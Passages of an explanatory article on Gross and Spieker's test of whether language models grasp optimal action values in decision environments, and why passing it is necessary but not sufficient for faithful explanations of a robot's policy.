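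Scores also differed widely between environments, which an average doesn't show. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river-crossing puzzle, but that puzzle is famous and the model may have seen the solution in training. In a job-scheduling task it scored 0.59, against 0.53 for random answers, and it named the best action in only a quarter of the cases. All three models tested are open, and Gross and Spieker caution that the results may not carry over to proprietary ones.

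They regard passing as a necessary condition for a faithful explanation. An explanation of a choice uses claims such as "this action is safer" or "that path is a dead end", and a model that gets these wrong cannot be trusted to explain a policy with them. The condition applies only to explanations that appeal to what is good or dangerous. "The robot always drives slowly" can be a true and complete account even if the model giving it cannot rank the speeds.

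Passing the test is not enough, because its questions are about optimal behaviour. In the test, Q(s,a) is the outcome of taking action a and then acting optimally, but the effect of replacing an action depends on what the actual policy does next. For example, turning into the unfamiliar side corridor would make the robot's outcome only slightly worse if it acted optimally afterwards, but much worse if it kept following its own policy. A language model with a perfect test score might therefore describe the robot's choice as unimportant.

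Gross and Spieker point out that the same method could grade questions about a particular policy, using the values from its induced Markov chain. That would expose the mistake about the side corridor, but not a false reason such as the claim that the robot slowed down because it detected ice, since driving slowly is better there.
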